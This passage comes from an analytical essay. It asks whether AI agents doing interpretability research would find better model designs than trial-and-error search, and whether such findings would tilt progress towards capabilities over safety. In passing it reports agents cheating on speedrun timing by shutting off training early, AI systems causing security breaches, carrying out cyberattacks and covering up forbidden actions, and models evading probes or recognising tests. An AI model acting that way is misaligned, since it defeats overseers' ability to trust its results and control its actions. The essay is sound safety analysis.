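The gate also shows that a small trial can mislead. It shortened a training run of about 2.8 minutes by roughly 0.3%. A very similar gate in Qiu, Wang and colleagues' much larger model was worth more than 50% extra training compute, by the rough rule used earlier. The comparison isn't exact, since the speedrun's gate reads only 12 of the numbers in the residual stream and the time spent computing it counts against the saving. Even so, an agent that ranked ideas by seconds saved in the speedrun would have put one of the most valuable near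 the bottom.

### The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Large companies make the improvements that matter most commercially, but publish much less about them. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the company's own code. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At this rate, the loss falls by as much in six months as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

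OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. gw (2026) gives a similar account from outside the company in *gw's Shortform*, writing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it succeeded, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of available compute within a few months.

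Part of the contrast might also come from how loss was measured. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the loss figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer tends to split text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Without a correction, the figures would understate progress before 2026 and make the later fall in loss look more sudden. Mowshowitz doubts that the whole pattern is an artefact.

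*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) has since reported Anthropic's pretraining loss, which also falls over time. But OpenAI has not published the causes of its acceleration in detail, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of it came from architecture changes, whether agents found any of those changes by trial, or whether interpretability contributed. The figures are therefore evidence that large improvements were still available in 2026, but not that either trial by agents or interpretability led to them.

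### When an explanation pays for itself

Whether an agent should investigate a model before trying a change depends on what a trial costs. Let c be the cost of testing one idea and p the chance that the idea works. Let k be the cost of investigating the model for each idea, and p′ the chance of success after the investigation. Each successful idea costs c/p without investigation and (c + k)/p′ with it, so investigating pays if

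p′/p > 1 + k/c

In the autoresearch run, about 1 in 35 trials succeeded. At an assumed $2.40 per chip-hour, a five-minute trial costs $0.20. If investigating before a trial costs $1, which is within the range that Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent spent on each feature, the investigation has to raise the success rate more than sixfold, to better than 1 in 6, to pay for itself. For trials this cheap, the agent would usually do better to spend the $1 on five more trials.

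The result changes when trials are expensive. Training each model in the Qwen Team's comparison of attention layers took about 6,000 chip-hours, or $14,400 at the same price. An investigation that cost $1,000 would pay for itself if it raised the success rate by just 7%, for example from 20% to 21.4%.

An explanation might raise the success rate in three ways. One is by narrowing the search. Gong and colleagues' method, for example, finds backup heads well only from the right starting group, and a description of which heads copy names could help identify that group.

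An explanation can also show why a trial failed. Prime Intellect's agents sometimes tested a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate, then gave up on it, and the company suspects that some of the abandoned ideas were good. In the speedrun, the textbook form of a variant called Exclusive Self-Attention narrowly missed the target loss in every run, but a version in which each head learns how much of the variant to use set a record. An agent that strictly kept or discarded each idea would have discarded this one after the textbook form failed.

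Third, explanation could help predict what will work at a larger scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* points out that the speedrun can't capture effects that depend on scale, and METR cites work which found that the largest efficiency gains have come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. A search that promotes only the winners of small trials would miss an idea that greatly improves large models but not small ones. If an agent knew what problem the idea solves, it could check whether the large model has that problem before starting a full training run.

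Advocates of search can reasonably answer that only a few ideas need an expensive trial. Karpathy plans to have a swarm of agents tune small models and promote the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones. Promoting ideas from small models to larger ones has already worked without interpretability. Muon, an optimizer invented in the speedrun, now trains models as large as Kimi K2. Jordan and colleagues also used an early version of the speedrun's training method to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which matched the largest version of GPT-2 on a test of common sense. The training cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline.

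Muon, however, drew on theory as well as experiment. It reshapes each update to a weight matrix so that all the update's directions have roughly equal strength. Jordan and colleagues took the method for this from a theoretical paper, then chose many of the details by experiment. So a mathematical understanding of training did help, but no agent had to inspect a trained model to get it.

An explanation also doesn't always transfer better than a score. Researchers explained why deep layers are weak and derived LayerNorm Scaling from that explanation, but the standard design performed better in very deep models. The diagnosis behind H3 was plausible but incomplete. An agent that relies on a wrong explanation may be worse off than one without any, because it will stop testing the ideas that the explanation rules out.

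Search may also become better at producing new ideas, which was its main weakness in Prime Intellect's tests. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably produce many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027. Its reasons are that its models suddenly began to solve major open problems in mathematics, and that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that people missed for years. If most of the remaining improvements are simple, agents might find them by reasoning about the architecture and testing changes, without examining a trained model's neurons.

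On current evidence, search has the better record. It has produced measured speedups at known cost, while interpretability's contributions to the speedrun saved a second or two each. But nearly all of this evidence comes from models so small that a trial costs less than a dollar, and by the formula, explanation is least likely to recover its cost when trials are that cheap.

### An experiment that would decide

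A direct comparison would give two teams of agents the same budget but let only one use interpretability tools. METR has called for a similar experiment in which human researchers work with and without AI, which The Decoder describes as hard to organise. It would be easier with agents, because a company can start many identical copies from the same point.

Both teams would use the same underlying model, starting code and library of papers. Both could see the loss, training speed and pruning scores, since these don't require explaining the model. One team could also record activations and attention, ablate components, and ask for labels. This work would use up part of its budget, leaving it with fewer training runs than the other team. Without that rule, the experiment would show only that the extra information is useful, not that it helps more than spending the same budget on training runs.

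The judges would then train each team's best design at a much larger scale than either team could use during the search, and test it on tasks neither had seen. A comparison at small scale would miss the main advantage explanation is supposed to have. It would also reward the kind of cheating METR observed, in which agents improved their times by shutting off parts of training just before it ended.

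One team of each kind would not be enough, because agents given the same task get different results. Suppose that the final speedups vary between identical teams with a standard deviation of σ, and that a company wants to detect a difference of δ. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

teams of each kind. If both σ and δ are half a percentage point, that is 16 with the tools and 16 without. With $10,000 for each team, as in METR's study, the searches would cost $320,000, not counting the larger training runs at the end. Running a cheap labelling pipeline on every neuron of Kimi K3 would cost about 36 times as much.

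Choosing the starting model would be harder than paying for the experiment. If the model had a well-known flaw, such as attention sinks, agents without tools could recall the published fix. A new, little-studied architecture would be a fairer choice.

The tools might also help simply because reading thousands of labels prompts an agent to think of more ideas, even if the labels are false. An experiment could test this by giving a third group of teams real labels shuffled among the neurons. If these teams did as well as the ones with correct labels, the benefit would come from the prompting, and a company could get it far more cheaply from a list of random words.

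The company should also run the whole experiment twice, once with trials that take minutes and once with trials that take thousands of chip-hours. The formula predicts that explanation will help little or not at all with the short trials, so if the teams with tools lost that version, the result would not count heavily against the fourth premise. Losing the version with large trials would count heavily against it, because a small rise in the success rate would have been enough to win. If the teams with tools won only that version, a company would have reason to stop scanning whole models for waste and use its interpretability agents to decide which designs deserve a large training run.

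## Whether such findings would tilt progress towards capabilities

Even if interpretability agents found better designs than search could, using them might do more harm than good. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, and safety research is meant to keep them under control. A finding about how a model works can help both. The fifth premise is that the gains would be large enough to affect the balance between them. Nobody has measured the effect, so the dispute rests on a few past cases, companies' stated priorities, and arguments that go back to at least 2019.

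### The debate over publishing

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two AI safety researchers, started a debate on the forum LessWrong about whether to publish interpretability research. One reason was H3, an alternative to attention that needs less compute. People in AI safety worried that Anthropic's work on induction heads had helped others design it.

Participants disagreed about how often research makes models more powerful by accident. One thought such accidents unlikely, since improving training is hard even for the many people trying to do it. Another pointed out that the physicists who studied nuclear fission had not been working on weapons, and guessed, without data, that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10%.

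They also disagreed about companies that do both kinds of work. One participant expected Anthropic's interpretability researchers to feel some pressure to produce work that excited their colleagues, many of whom wanted models to do more. Another thought the team chose its research directions almost independently.

A later forum post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, presents H3 as a real example of a danger that had until then been mostly theoretical. It also cites Hyena, a successor to H3 whose developers also credited research on the mechanisms of transformers. The post says either design is unlikely to bring powerful AI much closer. It still calls the risk a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, but says secrecy would slow a science that is probably crucial for alignment (making AI systems act as people intend).

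Chan replied that interpretability had inspired new designs before, but that none Chan knew of had kept its advantage as models grew. This was only mildly reassuring, because one lasting improvement could have a very large effect.

Three years later, H3's relatives have lasted better than predicted, both in the post and by Chan. Several of the strongest open models of 2026 contain layers of this kind. But interpretability mainly contributed a test for recall rather than the designs themselves. Nobody knows whether that work made the designs arrive earlier, or by how much.

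*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is a broader study of how interpretability and analysis work has influenced language processing research. It combined a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers, built around two major conferences and covering 2018 to 2023, with a survey of 138 researchers and a close reading of 556 papers. Other researchers cited interpretability and analysis work often, and many new methods built on its findings. But the most influential papers outside interpretability and analysis cited the findings without being driven by them. This supports Chan's view of the past, although citations measure influence imperfectly and the period studied ended before agents could run such research themselves.

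One commenter on the H3 post argued that even neutral findings would mostly help capabilities, because alignment is harder and fewer people work on it. Another objected that if developers already have a hundred ways to improve a model, one more adds little, while a first workable way to align it could be enormously valuable. This objection is strongest when ideas take little compute to test. When each trial takes thousands of chip-hours, a developer with a hundred ideas still needs to know which one to try.

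### Whether search still outcompetes interpretability

In 2019, Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability who later co-founded Anthropic, responded to an early version of the worry that interpretability would speed up capabilities. Olah called ordinary machine-learning research and automated architecture search "formidable competitors" to designing models from an understanding of how they work. Because interpretability would need a lot of progress to catch up, Olah expected it to bring significant safety benefits before it accelerated capabilities. Olah's best candidate for a case where interpretability had improved capabilities was the work on checkerboard patterns, which helped make models do what people intended more than it improved a standard benchmark.

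Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that a faster route to general AI could be worth opening if it were also easier to align, because developers who ignored safety and took the fastest route would then at least be taking a safer one. A third participant, who was less optimistic, suggested that theorists might explain today's best models, and experimenters would then use the explanations to narrow their search and produce a stronger model that again nobody understood.

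Agents now do both investigation and search, but that alone doesn't refute Olah, because search would keep its advantage if agents made both ten times cheaper. But agents don't cut both costs equally. By the previous section's formula, an investigation is justified if it raises the success rate by at least its cost divided by the cost of the trial. Much of an investigation's cost is the agent's labour, which gets cheaper as agents improve. The cost of a large trial is mostly chip time, which better agents do little to reduce.

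| Kind of trial | Cost of trial | Cost of investigation | Rise in success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute run | $0.20 | $1 | 500% |
| Five-minute run, cheaper agent | $0.20 | $0.10 | 50% |
| Large comparison | $14,400 | $1,000 | 7% |
| Large comparison, cheaper agent | $14,400 | $100 | 0.7% |

Olah's reply therefore still holds for small models, where search has the better record, but cheaper agents weaken it for large models. They weaken it less if their investigations also need a lot of chip time, and not at all if their explanations are wrong.

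Agents could also shorten the delay between a theory and its use. H3 appeared in the same year as the paper on induction heads, and came from a different group. An agent that both investigates and trains models could go from an observation to a test of a new layer in an afternoon, which would leave safety researchers no time to use the observation first.

The record so far is mixed on whether safety or capability benefits come first. Interpretability has helped developers investigate misbehaviour, and it has also contributed to H3, attention gates and a few speedrun records. Olah said in 2019 that signs of interpretability accelerating capabilities would call for more caution, and there are now some small signs of this.

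### Better design as the purpose

Some researchers see improving models as the purpose of interpretability. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes ordinary training as guesswork, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. The company wants to see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts to keep.

In the essay's example, a model trains on text in which somebody does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Without intervention, it learns both the arithmetic and the accent. To separate them, Goodfire calculates for each SAE feature

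effectᵢ = average over tokens of zᵢ × (g · dᵢ)

where zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, dᵢ is its pattern, and g is the gradient, which shows how changes in the residual stream would affect the loss. Labels on the features with the largest effects show that training would change pirate speech, arithmetic and various irrelevant habits, such as starting sentences with "So". If a person has asked the model to stop talking like a pirate, the training method can leave out that part.

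Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns the accent another way. Goodfire reports better results with methods that don't work against the training objective. To reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), it used a probe as a source of reward, but ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model so that the model in training couldn't easily learn to evade it. The probe could still detect hallucinations after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning (training based on rewards).

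This approach is meant to make models both safer and more efficient to train. A sentence of feedback contains far more information than a single reward, so a model that could use all of it should need fewer examples. Goodfire expects a dramatically better return on computing power, though the essay describes current methods as suited mainly to relatively simple behaviours. If Goodfire is right, the safety benefit will be hard to separate from the capabilities benefit, because both come from controlling what the model learns.

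Intentional design changes what a model learns in training, mostly after pretraining, so it also wouldn't need agents to scan the model for dead or redundant parts. Goodfire suggests reserving interpretability agents for testing the finished model, since a tool that runs during training has to use little compute. Using different tools for training and testing would also reduce the risk that a model learns to look safe to the tool that tests it.

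Some worry that interpretability could help AI systems improve themselves into a superintelligence. Goodfire responds that it isn't trying to build one and wants to extract scientific knowledge from specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But other developers can use any methods Goodfire publishes, regardless of its own plans.

### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

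In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times. The talks came while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company that summer. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

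The two companies did not agree on a sale. A Chinese summary of the reporting, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* (2026), adds that the price under discussion was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

Goodfire is now also working with OpenAI as one of four outside organisations that will assess OpenAI's models and safeguards, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) says Goodfire's researchers will analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training runs and to check alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements.

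A leading developer has documented an interest in interpretability, and the documented use is safety. Debugging a training run for any reason could also produce a more capable model, but neither company has reported such a gain from this work.

### Where large teams are putting their effort

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from research that would produce a complete inventory of a model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team stopped focusing on ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measures progress on tasks that stand in for them. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says one influence was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

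Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted over the past year towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading what they write may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning. Another reason is demand for investigations into why models carried out real cyberattacks or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

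These priorities suggest that both teams will spend little agent time looking for waste. An agent that investigates a cyberattack examines the parts of the model involved in the attack, and has no reason to search 250 million neurons for idle ones. However, the announcements cover only interpretability teams. The people who train models can run the same tools, and some of them already study model internals. Alibaba's Qwen researchers, for example, studied attention sinks as part of designing better models. Most companies publish little about such work, so the total effort that goes into looking for waste is unknown.

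### How much time a finding could save

One way to judge an improvement's size is by how long ordinary progress would take to match it. The attention gate, which came partly from interpretability, lowered the loss by 0.045 in one experiment and by 0.008 in another with much longer training. The table compares these gains with the rates at which OpenAI's pretraining loss fell before and after February 2026.

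| Fall in loss | Time to match it at the earlier rate | Time to match it at the recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 4 months | 19 days |
| 0.045 | 2 years | 3.5 months |

This is only a rough guide, because the losses come from different models and different text. It also attributes the whole gain to interpretability, although removing attention sinks explained only part of that gain. If search would have found the same change three months later, the finding gives a developer only a three-month advantage.

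Given the recent rate of progress, a single finding of this size would hardly change the balance between safety and capabilities. A steady supply of them could, and the fifth premise depends on such a supply. But the only documented findings are occasional contributions by people. It is conjecture that agents would find many more, that they would find them before search did, and that safety work would benefit less.

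### Publishing, delaying, restricting or redirecting the work

Publishing everything lets outside researchers check the findings and build on them. In the discussion of H3, one interpretability researcher argued that barriers to sharing would seriously damage a young academic field, and that this outweighed some help to capabilities. The researcher also thought junior researchers worry too much, since their first papers are unlikely to have much effect either way. The argument is less convincing for a company with thousands of agents. Most of their findings might be harmless too, but the company would publish far more of them, and it couldn't take back any that turned out to substantially help capabilities.

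A company could instead delay publication for, say, six months, so that safety researchers could use a finding first. Outsiders could still check it afterwards. But the company could use the finding in its own models during the delay, which would give it a private lead without slowing progress. Six months is also a long time at the current pace of AI development, and other developers might find the same improvement by search before the delay ended.

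Delaying only the risky findings requires identifying them. Suppose agents produce 10,000 findings, of which 200 could make models more capable. A screening system that catches 80% of those 200 and wrongly holds back 10% of the other 9,800 would hold back 1,140 findings, only 160 of them risky, and release 40 risky ones.

A further step is to restrict who can see the findings. The post on H3 suggests learning from military research, where people share results with colleagues without making them public. One commenter would give certain findings only to the alignment teams of AI companies and a trusted outside group. This could keep findings from competitors, but the people best able to use them to build stronger models work at the same companies as the alignment teams. A strict barrier between the interpretability and training teams would be awkward, because knowing why a model misbehaves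 helps little unless somebody changes the training.

Controlling the use of an improvement may make more sense than controlling knowledge of it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) that Anthropic is moving more research into secure environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Before using a significant algorithmic advance in training, it also assesses whether the advance is safe and whether it can still monitor the resulting models. Such a check would cover improvements from search as well as from interpretability. But it depends on the judgement of a company that benefits from the improvement, and it doesn't bind anyone else.

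The remaining option is to direct agents to safety questions. A commenter on the H3 post recommended studying models' values, arguing that Anthropic's broad exploration of transformers had mostly helped capabilities, while narrower work on values had produced a new way to steer models. Targeted investigations would also be cheaper than a complete survey. Using agents to label every neuron in Kimi K3 would cost at least $98 million by the earlier estimate, enough for 98,000 investigations at $1,000 each.

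Others replied that broad research is more likely to help with problems nobody has thought of yet, and that a narrow approach may do little towards a full solution to alignment. Research on safety questions can also produce harmful findings. One participant worried that studying when models understand their own situation could help someone build models that understand it much better. Agents investigating deception might produce such a finding, though agents looking for dead neurons would be unlikely to.
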